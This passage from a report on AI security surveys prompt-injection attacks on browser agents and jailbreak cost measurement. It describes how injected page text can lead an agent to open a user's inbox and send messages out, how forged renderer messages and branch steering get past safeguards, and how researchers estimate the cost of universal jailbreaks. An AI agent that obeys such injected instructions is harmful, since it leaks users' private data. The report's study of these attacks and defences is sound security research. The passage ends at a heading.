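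If the agent follows the comment, the attacker has hijacked it by prompt injection. To do damage, the agent still has to open the inbox, read the messages and send them somewhere, and a developer can block any of these steps even if the attacker has completely fooled the model. This kind of containment isn't possible for a chatbot's answer about weapons.

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng et al., 2025) repeats the programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb that an agent is easy to exploit if it can reach sensitive data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. As with Chromium's Rule of 2, removing any one of the three would prevent theft of the data. But a useful shopping agent needs some of each, so developers mostly try to limit all three to what the task requires.

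### How an agent gets around site isolation

Site isolation keeps the recipe site's code in its own process, where it cannot read the user's email. But an agent brings pages from many sites into one model and acts on all of them with the user's logins. Text on the recipe page can then lead the agent to act on the email site without breaking any of the browser's boundaries. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), written on behalf of Chrome's security team, acknowledges that an unrestricted agent can become a way around site isolation if an attacker gains control of it.

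Agents can also help attackers who use ordinary browser exploits. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) examines two open-source browsers with built-in agents and seven browser extensions that add one. In most of these products, the user types a request into a side panel, and a privileged background process queries the model and carries out the actions. Each web page runs in a renderer, alongside a small piece of the agent's code that exchanges messages with the background process.

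Lee and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already taken over a renderer through a memory error, much as Chromium's designers did in 2008. The attacker can then send the background process a message that looks like a new request from the user, such as one to open the inbox, or ask for data that the agent has stored. An attacker who controls a renderer normally needs another exploit to escape the sandbox and reach another site, but didn't need one with these agents.

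The forged requests worked on eight of the nine products. The exception, WebPilot, could do little more than summarise pages. All nine leaked stored data, and seven of them leaked the secret key for the user's AI service. In one demonstration, the researchers made an agent fetch a submitted paper from a test copy of a conference website. In another, an agent used the user's earlier conversations to tailor a phishing email and sent it from the user's Gmail account. These tests relied on known flaws in an old version of Chromium, so a real attacker would need a flaw that the victim had not yet patched.

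The paper's title overstates its findings. The browser already records which site each message comes from, and a hijacked renderer cannot change that record. The products' developers had not checked the record, and adding a few lines of code to check it stops the forged requests. Lee and colleagues also left out closed products such as Chrome's own agent, which are harder to analyse.

One repair made matters worse. After the researchers reported the problem, BrowserOS's developers moved request handling to a small server on the user's computer. Lee and colleagues found that a malicious page could send forged requests directly to this server without exploiting a memory error.

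### Chrome's design of December 2025

The main model in Chrome's agent, the planner, reads web pages and proposes each action. Google trains it on known attacks and marks page content so that it prioritizes the user's instructions. Parker still describes the planner as inherently vulnerable to prompt injection, and most of the design consists of checks around it.

The User Alignment Critic, a model separate from the planner, examines each proposed action and can veto it. It receives a description of the action but none of the untrusted page content. If the user asked for lasagne ingredients and the planner proposes opening the inbox, the critic only has to decide whether opening the inbox helps buy them. After a veto, the planner tries again, and if it keeps failing, it can return control to the user.

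Parker claims only that a web page cannot poison the critic directly. The description still comes from a planner that has read the attacker's comment, so an attacker could try to make a harmful action look relevant to the task. Parker gives no success rates, but Lee and colleagues tested a similar check on two of their products, using 100 tasks with an injected instruction in each. The attack success rate fell from 89% to zero on BrowserOS and from 52% to zero on the extension Nanobrowser. On BrowserOS, 85 of the attacks failed because the researchers no longer showed page content to the part of the agent that plans, and the check stopped the other 15. These attacks only tried to make the agent open one address, and the researchers did not adapt them to the new check, so a persistent attacker might do better.

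In Chrome's design, the browser keeps two lists of sites for each session, which Parker calls Agent Origin Sets. The agent can read sites on the read-only list. It can also click and type on those on the read-writable list. In the example, the recipe site would be on the first list and the shop on the second. The email site would be on neither, so the browser would not send its contents to the model. The browser also leaves out embedded frames, such as advertisements, that come from unlisted sites.

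This is the part of the design most like site isolation, because the browser enforces the lists whatever the planner proposes. A model still decides what goes on the lists, but without seeing untrusted content. Google began with a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable list. Parker explained that it was hard to get the balance right before seeing how the restrictions affected people's tasks, and that Google would keep adjusting the restrictions.

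**Fixed checks on addresses.** A web address can carry stolen data, because opening it sends the whole address to the site's owner. Chrome therefore accepts an address written by the model only if it is known and public. This check is ordinary code, so text on a page cannot override it. When the planner proposes a new site, or a page tries to send the agent to one, a variant of the critic first decides whether the site is relevant.

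**Confirmations.** The agent asks the user before it visits a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services. It also asks before signing in with a saved password, which the model never sees. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" for permission before making a purchase or sending a message, or ask the user to complete the step. The wording suggests this last confirmation depends partly on a model recognising the action as a purchase or message.

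A classifier also scans each page for prompt injection while the planner works. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate serious breaches of these boundaries, twice what it paid for the site isolation flaw it fixed in October 2026.

### Attacks from a permitted site

Suppose the shopping list is in an email from the user's partner. The agent then needs both the email site and the shop, so the lists have to permit both. A review posted by an attacker on the shop's page might lead the agent to copy the user's emails into a public review there, without involving any unlisted site.

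The browser also cannot always identify who wrote the content of a page. Websites load scripts from advertisers and other companies, and these scripts can write text directly into the page. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) examined 1,270 real pages and found that the browser's usual method attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. Hiding unrelated frames, as Chrome does, misses third-party text written into the page this way.

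Iqbal's alternative records which script created each element and shows the model one element at a time, so an advertisement's text cannot affect the decision about the checkout button. In tests with injected attacks on 1,091 pages, 12.8% got through the planning stage, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. Under Iqbal's method, the attacks that got through could only trigger a request for the user's consent. The method disrupted 3.7% of tasks. It covers attacks by third parties on a page and assumes that the site itself is honest.

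Meng and colleagues similarly complain that, under Chrome's lists, a single permission to write on a shop's site covers searching, posting a review and spending $500. Several research designs set finer limits.

### A separate model for each app

*ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) applied process isolation to assistants that use third-party apps. Each app gets its own copy of the model and its own memory. A central program, the hub, passes messages between apps only with the user's permission. A recipe app that reads the attacker's comment could reach the email app only through the hub, and the user would see the request.

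Wu and colleagues tried 1,598 attacks on a GPT-4 assistant whose apps shared one model, and 20.2% succeeded. With the apps isolated, 7.6% of the attacks reached a permission request, so even a user who approved every request would probably have been safer than before. Every request also carried a warning.

Isolation works best when each task divides neatly into apps. If one browser agent reads every site with the same model, there is nothing to separate. Isolation also can't stop a malicious email from misleading the email app, so the system asks the user for approval before taking irreversible actions such as sending a message.

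### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind that partly inspired Chrome's critic, separates planning from reading. One model writes a complete plan from the user's request before the agent opens any page. A second, quarantined model reads the pages and supplies values the plan requires, such as the position of a button. It cannot add steps, so if the plan for buying lasagne ingredients has no step that opens the inbox, the comment cannot add one. Security researchers call this property *control-flow integrity*.

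*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so its plan has to cover everything that might appear there. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 in an older test where agents used well-defined tools. About half of the steps in the new plans were fallbacks that a given run never used.

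The researchers report that the protected agent kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, but that figure allows five attempts. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the protected version solved 62 (57%) when it could try five different plans and 31 (28%) with a single plan. A user ordering groceries cannot let the agent try five times and keep the best result, so 28% is the more realistic figure for that model. However, performance depended mostly on the planning model, and planning models have since improved.

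The plan also leaves a gap that Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. A sensible plan includes a branch for closing a cookie notice. If the quarantined model mistakes an advertisement for one, the agent clicks on it and may land on the attacker's site while still following the plan. The researchers tried two defenses, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and consulting a second model, and found attacks that got past both.

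*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tests this gap with 101 tasks. Attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against the two-model design, close to the 94.4% against an ordinary agent. The researchers then set limits on each branch in advance, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send. No attacks succeeded with these limits, and the agent kept 97% of the performance of the two-model design, which had already lost some performance. An attack counted as successful when an action broke the limits in force, so a score near zero is partly a result of how success was defined.

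### Rules on web requests

An instruction to click at a certain point on the screen does not determine what the click will do, since the same click might open a menu or delete an account. Meng and colleagues therefore enforce rules on the requests the browser sends to websites. A request to a shop's order address means the agent is placing an order, whichever button it clicked. Chromium's browser kernel checks the renderer's messages for a similar reason.

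Their system, ceLLMate, works in four steps:

1. The website publishes a list, called an agent sitemap, of its important requests and what each one does.
2. The website or another trusted party writes rules for these actions, such as "allow a purchase up to a maximum amount".
3. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and selects the fewest rules that would let the agent complete it. It sees no untrusted content, and the user confirms the selection.
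4. A browser extension checks every request against the selected rules and blocks the rest.

For the lasagne task, the rules might allow searching, filling the basket and one order of up to $50. The system can also count orders, so that a hijacked agent can't place two orders of $49. It would block any request to the email site.

To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had full control of the agent. They wrote scripts that attempted 12 attacks on the software-development site GitLab, such as deleting projects and stealing access keys, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. They chose attacks that required a forbidden action, and they acknowledge that ceLLMate cannot prevent misuse of permitted actions. If the rules allow the agent to post comments, for example, ceLLMate does not check what the comments contain.

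### Tracking where data came from

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles permitted sites by tracking the data. It gives every piece of a page two labels. The integrity label marks the piece as trusted or untrusted, and the readers label lists the sites allowed to receive it. A shop's price is trusted and public, a customer review is untrusted and public, and the user's address is trusted but may be sent only to the shop.

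The agent starts with a trusted context, and the system replaces untrusted or private content with placeholders. A quarantined model can process the hidden content without showing it to the agent. If the agent opens a placeholder, its context takes on the stricter label. For example, opening an untrusted review makes the whole context untrusted. Opening private data with readers *R* reduces the context's permitted readers from *R*ctx to *R*ctx ∩ *R*, the sites on both lists.

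Before each action, the system applies one or both of two tests:

- **Trusted action:** neither the context nor the action's inputs contain anything untrusted.
- **Permitted flow:** the receiving site is on the list of readers for all the data involved.

A click or submission on a site where the user may have an account has to pass the trusted-action test. Filling in a form without submitting it, or any interaction with an untrusted site, has to pass only one of the two tests. If an action fails the required check, the system asks the user.

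In the example, the agent would normally see a placeholder instead of the attacker's comment. If it opened the placeholder and tried to email the user's messages to the attacker, that action would fail the trusted-action test. If it tried to send them to the attacker's website, that action would fail both tests.

The researchers built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, and ran them with five recent models. They let the attacker dictate a model's output whenever the model had read untrusted content, so the results do not depend on how well a model resists prompt injection. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while between 53% and 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, which asks for approval only when data moves from one site to another. With two of the five models, SPIDES also completed more tasks than the unprotected agent, partly because hiding phishing messages and passwords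 from the main model avoided some refusals by the model provider's safety classifiers.

SPIDES depends heavily on websites labelling their content correctly. On a site that the user has listed as trusted, unlabelled content counts as trusted and public. A shop that never labelled its reviews would leave the agent open to an attack in one of them. Iqbal doubts that sites will do this work, since they have been slow to adopt even established security measures. The same doubt applies to ceLLMate's sitemaps. Meng and colleagues themselves mention that most websites took about two decades to adopt standard encryption.

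| Design | What the attacker controls | What the design guarantees | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | A malicious app, or content that an app reads | No app reaches another app's data without the user's permission | No loss of accuracy in its tests; less than 30% extra time for three-quarters of requests |
| CaMeL, as adapted by Foerster and colleagues | Part of what appears on the screen | The agent takes no action outside the plan | 43% of previously solved tasks lost with five attempts, 72% with one; 1.88 times as much text to process |
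| ceLLMate | Part of a trusted site, or all of an untrusted one | The agent sends no request outside the approved rules | 7.25–15% longer to load a series of pages |
| SPIDES | A website, a user's post or an embedded frame | Untrusted content cannot cause an account action or leak private data without the user's approval | 67–86% of tasks completed, depending on the model; 1.84 approvals per completed task |

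The performance losses are not directly comparable because each group used different tasks and models. Meng and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent completes under their rules.

### Detectors on their own

Classifiers that look for prompt injection are much easier to deploy than any of these designs, since they need no cooperation from websites and no new way of planning. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, released publicly. The researchers generated 14,719 realistic pages, some with attacks, and trained a mid-sized open-weight model on three-quarters of them. On the rest, it caught 84% of attacks and took under a second per page. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught about 80% and took 23 to 36 seconds.

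Zhang and colleagues set the detector to flag about 1% of harmless pages, but an agent may read dozens of pages for one task. If false positives were independent, the detector would have about a 40% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless pages. The detector also did worse when attacks appeared in parts of a page that its training had not covered. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false positives, fell from 0.905 to 0.788.

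The security company Lasso tested the detector soon after its release. *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports that, after a few hours of work with standard techniques, the detector classified about 36% of malicious prompts as safe, often with high confidence. It had missed 16% in its developers' own test. The 36% rate is more relevant to a persistent attacker, who would need fewer than three attempts on average, than to ordinary websites, where the rate may differ because Lasso deliberately chose disguised attacks. An attacker can also download the detector and test disguises in private, just as attackers can test exploits on their own copy of a browser.

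Lasso tested the detector as the only defence, whereas Zhang and colleagues present it as one layer among several, which seems the right use for it. A detector that catches most attacks makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but if it misses the comment under the recipe, it doesn't keep the agent out of the inbox.

Models sometimes follow an injected instruction during a task even though they can identify it as an attack, according to *BrowseSafe++* (2026). The benchmark contains 38,675 pairs of pages, built mostly from prompt injections found on live websites. Even strong detectors flagged many of its harmless pages as attacks.

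### Broken tasks and careless approvals

Strict rules make an agent less useful. In the test by Lee and colleagues, BrowserOS completed 20% of its tasks without the added protection and 14% with it. That is a loss of nearly a third of the tasks it could complete, which they call modest, although some of the loss may be chance because the test had only 100 tasks. Some tasks are bound to suffer because they require the agent to take instructions from a page. If the user says "follow the steps on this page to claim my refund", a planner that cannot read the page has little information to plan from. ceLLMate refuses even "purchase a coffee maker", because the request does not name a shop.

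The usual compromise is to ask the user for approval when the rules would otherwise stop the task. Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal user who can always tell a harmless request from a harmful one. Real users may not read the requests, especially if nearly all of them are harmless. At 1.84 approvals per task, someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day would see about 18 requests. SOPGuard needed only 0.22 per task because it let most of the attacks through.

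Careless approval does less harm if the user is asked before the agent reads anything untrusted, as in ceLLMate. An attacker then can't influence what the user sees, and one decision covers the whole task. Making approval part of something the user would do anyway also helps, as with Chromium's file upload dialog. Chrome's agent similarly stops at the payment page and leaves the last step to the user, who has a reason to check the total.

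A limit set in advance can still be wrong. Meng and colleagues tested three models on retail tasks, 32 of which required a specific value, such as a maximum price. The models chose both the right rules and the right values for 81–97% of those 32 tasks. In the remaining cases, the user would have to notice the mistake before approving the limit.

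## Measuring what it costs to break a model

Lee and colleagues tested their relevance check without adapting the attacks to it, and many published tests of safeguards have the same weakness. The success rate of a fixed list of attacks can help a developer compare two versions of a model, but it gives little idea of what a persistent attacker would have to spend.

### Success rates on a fixed list

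Success rates are still a common way to report how safe a model is. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds. In November 2026, it reported a chance of 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

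Breaking either model would cost too little to deter an attacker, even though the first looks four times as safe. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 71 tries on average against the first model and 18 against the second. At five cents a try, that is $3.55 for the first and 90 cents for the second.

The rate also depends on which attacks are on the list. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that this open-weight model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and up to 99.4% when they used one fixed attack. A list without that attack would have made the model look very well defended.

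An average rate hides differences between attackers as well. Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people adapt their attacks as they go. In one set of results, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. Only 1,179 of them ever succeeded, averaging 133 breaks each. If everyone had had a 2.8% chance on each message, almost anybody who sent 200 would have succeeded at least once. Some of those who failed probably gave up early, but skill seems to vary enormously, and defenders mostly have to worry about the skilled attackers.

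Cost is a better measure than a success rate on somebody else's list because it can be compared with an attacker's resources and used directly in the break-even condition as *F*, the cost of finding a method. It comes in three main forms: money, hours of expert work, and queries sent to the model. Queries matter separately because a developer can see each one sent to a hosted model.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

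Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested how far success rates on fixed lists can mislead. They attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, using methods tuned to each defence. Some attacks used automated search, in which a program proposes an attack, scores the result and tries again. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 human attackers.

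| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the model's input | 3 | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| A separate detector | 4 | 71% for one, over 90% for the others |
| A hidden test that the attacker is not supposed to know | 2 | 76–95% for one; the other failed in every case |

MetaSecAlign, one of the trained models, had let through 2% of a standard set of prompt injections, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time on the same kind of task. Keeping a defence's design secret helped only a little. Against MELON, one of the defences that rely on a hidden test, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing the design and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

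Nasr and colleagues tested mostly research defences, one at a time, so the results don't carry over directly to a commercial model with several layers. They also caution that the rates aren't comparable between defences, because they followed each original paper's test. But the results are strong evidence that a low rate on a fixed list is almost no guide to how a defence will perform against an attacker who knows it.

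They did not measure what their attacks cost. They deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and argue that a defence is not secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. That is a sensible test of whether a defence works in principle. But browsers have never passed it, and they still protect most people quite well because an exploit chain is expensive. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how expensive it is to break.

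### FAR.AI's test of July 2026

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tried to estimate the cost of breaking four leading models. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced attacker chose another 500 by judgement, without tailoring them to any particular model.

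They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages:

1. They tried each combination on eight requests per field and kept it for that field if at least half succeeded.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 different requests and again required half.
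3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and field.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |

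An expert's combination was about 12 times as likely as a random one to work on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. If query costs fell in proportion, a universal jailbreak would cost about $5 on Grok and $11 on Gemini, plus the expert's time.

The results differed between fields. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, says $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". The technical report contradicts this, since even among the expert's combinations, none was universal for biology on that model.

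Timm and colleagues published the results with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily found attack of the kinds they tested can reliably get usable help in the five fields. They based the standard on defences that some developers already use in production, so a model that fails lacks protection that some competitors have. A model that passes may still be open to other attacks, but the standard seems a fair minimum to ask for, particularly because attackers can try another model when one refuses them.

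Newer models have since replaced most of those four, and a new version can be harder or easier to break than the last. Grok 4.5 resisted the biology jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but was as weak or weaker in the other fields. Timm and colleagues promised updates as developers release new models, but in November 2026 *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still listed only the original four. Those models' scores shouldn't be applied to Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2.

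### How the cost formula works

The $58 and $278 are simply the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, and 63 jailbreaks may include many small variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a careful attacker would spend to find one and confirm that it was reliable:

cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*N* ÷ *W*) × *r*

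- *c* is the average price of one query.
- *s* is the average chance that a candidate passes a quick screen of eight requests.
- *N* is the number of candidates in the pool.
- *W* is the number of candidates expected to pass both the screen and a full test.
- *r* is a correction for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful candidates share no techniques, and rises as they overlap.

With the full test of 103 requests, an attacker has at most a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak that really works on only 75% of requests, and an 80% chance of accepting one that works on 85%.

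Suppose a query costs five cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, and 20 out of 1,000 would pass both tests. The attacker uses an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per candidate and has to try 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 candidates, for a total of 875 queries. If the 20 overlap enough to make *r* 1.5, the total rises to about 1,300 queries, or $66. An attacker who skipped the screen and gave every candidate the full test would spend about $390.

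By this formula, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost between $102 (chemical weapons) and $206 (hacking), excluding biology. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range was $307 to $581. These estimates depend a good deal on the method. The launch post lists hacking as Grok's cheapest field, at $24, but by the formula it is the most expensive of the four fields where random search found anything. The formula gives less weight to near-duplicates and to jailbreaks that barely reach 75%, which presumably explains much of the difference.

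The cost estimates also depend on the attacker's assumed habits. Without the screen, Gemini's median cost across the five fields rises from $393 to $3,300. The order of the four models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts. The formula counts only queries, leaving out wages, closed accounts and the cost of building the toolkit, which the attacker is assumed to have already.

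### What zero successes in 1,000 can rule out

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, *W* is zero, so the formula gives no estimate. Timm and colleagues instead report that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200.

That figure comes from a standard statistical calculation. If a share *q* of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of drawing 1,000 at random and finding none would be (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.3%, so zero successes rule out a share above 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not a smaller one. The pool contains more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of that would be more than 300,000 working jailbreaks.

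The researchers therefore set *W* to three, so the attacker tests about 333 candidates. The full test takes 103 queries per candidate, or about 34,000 in total. At a total cost of $14,200, each query costs roughly 41 cents.

The limit mostly reflects the size of the test. It is the same for both models, and for biology on Grok and Gemini, so it can't reflect how well any one of them resisted. If the researchers had drawn 10,000 combinations and found nothing, the limit would have been ten times as high for the same model.

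The published limit of $14,200 may also be too high for a careful attacker. It is the same with or without the quick screen, which suggests the calculation assumes nearly every candidate goes on to the full test. On a well-defended model, the screen would presumably reject nearly all candidates after eight requests, and testing the same 333 would then cost about $1,100.

Some working jailbreaks may have gone unnoticed too. Automated graders decided whether each answer counted as a success, and compared with human judgement they missed 23.6% of real successes overall and a third in biology. If the biology rate applied evenly, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average and fail the 75% test. This could partly explain why random search found nothing in biology on the two weaker models, but it can't fully explain it, because ten of the expert's combinations passed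 in biology on Grok 4.3.

The test's most important limit is that Timm and colleagues excluded every attack method that adjusts to the target's responses, because running such a search for each of hundreds of combinations would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave also describes the test as deliberately not the hardest possible. The test is therefore good at identifying weak models but much less informative about strong ones.

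### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The experts can adapt their attacks to whatever the model does. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Experts broke the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

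The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so the loss of accuracy from jailbreaking offered little protection.

Breaking a model took a long time only in the fields that developers defend most heavily. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute gives times of about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. Across the models in one public contest, researchers at the institute found that scores on a hard science exam explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness. They attribute the differences mainly to how much effort each developer put into its defences.

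Results from 2026 can be compared directly with the FAR.AI test. The institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the news site The Decoder. That is $900 of labour at $150 an hour, the equivalent of the $300,000 a year assumed earlier for an exploit developer. Timm and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, with all 1,500 combinations, and found no universal jailbreak in any field.

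OpenAI changed the safeguards after the institute's test, so the FAR.AI researchers may have faced a stronger system. But according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, the institute also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the next model, GPT-5.6, was released. It found some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, and the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Sol was one of the two models that had resisted every combination FAR.AI tried.

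So "more than $14,200" is a lower bound for someone who draws combinations at random from FAR.AI's pool. A skilled person who learns from each refusal may well spend less.

Each expert-hours figure describes a few very skilled people working on one system, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer. The 2025 figures cover biology and the 2026 figures cover hacking, so comparing them can't show whether safeguards as a whole improved between those years.

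### Automated search

In 2025, people were still better than programs at breaking models. On a subset of their tests, Nasr and colleagues found that automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded every time. They describe the automated methods of the time as slow, expensive and hard to tune. One well-known method from 2023 needs 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to produce one short attack.

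By February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AI agents can do more of this work, because they can read a refusal, guess what caused it and decide what to try next, much as an expert does.

An agent mainly changes what the attacker pays for, replacing expert hours with queries and computing. Seven hours of an expert's time might cost $1,050, while an agent that needs 20,000 queries at two cents each would cost $400. When the price of a query halves, so does the agent's cost, but the expert's wages stay the same. Someone with little skill can also run an agent that somebody else built, so the institute's expectation that a novice would need far more time may soon be wrong.

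However, the search becomes easier to notice, because 20,000 queries about the same forbidden subject are much more conspicuous than the few hundred messages an expert might send in seven hours. The attacker can spread the queries over many accounts, but then has to pay for the accounts. For a hosted model, the number of queries may therefore become the most useful of the three measures. It doesn't fall when computing gets cheaper, and the developer can act on it.

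Developers can run the same agents on their own models before release, without risking the loss of accounts. Whether automation helps attackers or defenders more will depend partly on who searches for weaknesses first and how quickly the developer can fix them.

### How browser makers measure the same thing

Browser makers have no exact measure either, but they have several rough ones that partly make up for each other's faults.

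At hacking contests such as Pwn2Own, researchers attack fully updated browsers for prizes announced in advance. A win proves that someone could build the exploit and thought the money and reputation were worth the work. Contestants prepare beforehand, so the few minutes an attack takes on stage don't measure the work involved. If nobody enters, the browser may be too hard to attack or the prize may be too small.

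The length of the exploit chain measures design more directly, and a defender can test each boundary alone, as V8's developers do with their sandbox. The number of layers around a model is less informative, since one jailbreak may get past all of them. A developer could still test each safeguard alone by switching off the others and timing how long experts take to break it. If three layers take two hours each and six hours together, attackers are probably defeating them one at a time, but if they take only two hours together, the extra layers add very little.

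Prices are the third measure, but models have no equivalent. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that its dollar figures reflect how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay on a market. Working time allows a rough comparison. The shortest estimate from DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees, six months for one zero-day exploit, is about 1,000 working hours, some 140 times as long as the seven-hour jailbreak. The two give an attacker very different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that even well-defended models still take much less work to break than browsers.

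### What a trustworthy figure would need

A cost figure that a developer could rely on would need at least the following:

- **A fixed definition of success.** The FAR.AI researchers required success on 75% of 72 requests, while Cunningham and colleagues set their bar at more than five of eight. A cost under one definition can't be compared with a cost under the other.
- **Attackers who adapt.** They should know how the safeguards work and include both skilled people and automated search, since either may find what the other misses.
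- **All three costs.** A figure in dollars alone hides whether the attacker needed a rare expert or 20,000 conspicuous queries. Testers should also count the accounts that the developer would have closed along the way.
- **The exact system and date.** The Decoder reports that the institute could not verify how well OpenAI's final changes to GPT-5.5 worked. The six hours therefore describe an earlier version of the safeguards, and the cost of breaking the final version is unknown.
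- **The failed attempts.** Leaving these out makes a model look much cheaper to break than it is.

Suppose five experts each get up to 40 hours to break a model. Two succeed, after 7 and 22 hours, and three run out of time. The group worked 149 hours in total for two successes, so if the chance of success is the same in every hour, the estimated average is about 75 hours per success. Averaging only the two successful times gives 14.5 hours, which is too low because it leaves out the 120 hours the other three worked. If all five had failed, the 200 hours would support a minimum estimate of about 67 hours per success, by the same reasoning that gave an upper limit of three in 1,000 after zero successes in 1,000 attempts.

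That reasoning has limits when many people each work for a short time. Testers spent 4,720 hours on Sharma and colleagues' prototype, which would support a minimum of nearly 1,600 hours, but each person averaged only 26. If an attack takes one person 100 hours of learning from failures, most of the testers stopped long before they could have found it.

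## Finding weaknesses first and grading how serious they are

A test that lasts a few weeks will miss flaws that take longer to find, so browser makers never stop searching. Their machines test the code around the clock, outsiders can report flaws for money at any time, and since 2023 language models have done a growing share of the work. Model developers have adopted parts of this approach, usually with shorter programmes and stricter rules.

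### How browser makers search

*Fuzzing*, or random-input testing, means giving a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see what breaks. A fuzzer for an image decoder might start with valid pictures, change some bytes at random and run the decoder on the results. If a changed picture makes the decoder run code it hadn't reached before, the fuzzer keeps that picture and changes it further. Developers run the fuzzer on a special build of the browser that stops as soon as it misuses memory, because many such errors would otherwise go unnoticed. Fuzzing is good at finding simple memory errors but much worse at finding flaws triggered only by a precise series of steps that each look legitimate.

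Bounties bring in outsiders to look for the remaining bugs. According to Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, Google treats a bug as already known and pays nothing if one of its fuzzers finds it within 48 hours of an outsider's report. Otherwise, it pays the first person whose report contains enough to reproduce the bug. Researchers can report a bug immediately and send a working exploit later, normally within six weeks, for a higher reward. This lets Google start fixing the bug while the researcher is still working out how serious it is.

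The Pwn2Own contest, which began in 2007, covers complete attacks on finished products. Its organisers buy the winning exploits and give the details to the product's maker, which normally has 90 days to fix the flaws before the organisers publish them.

### What AI found in Chrome

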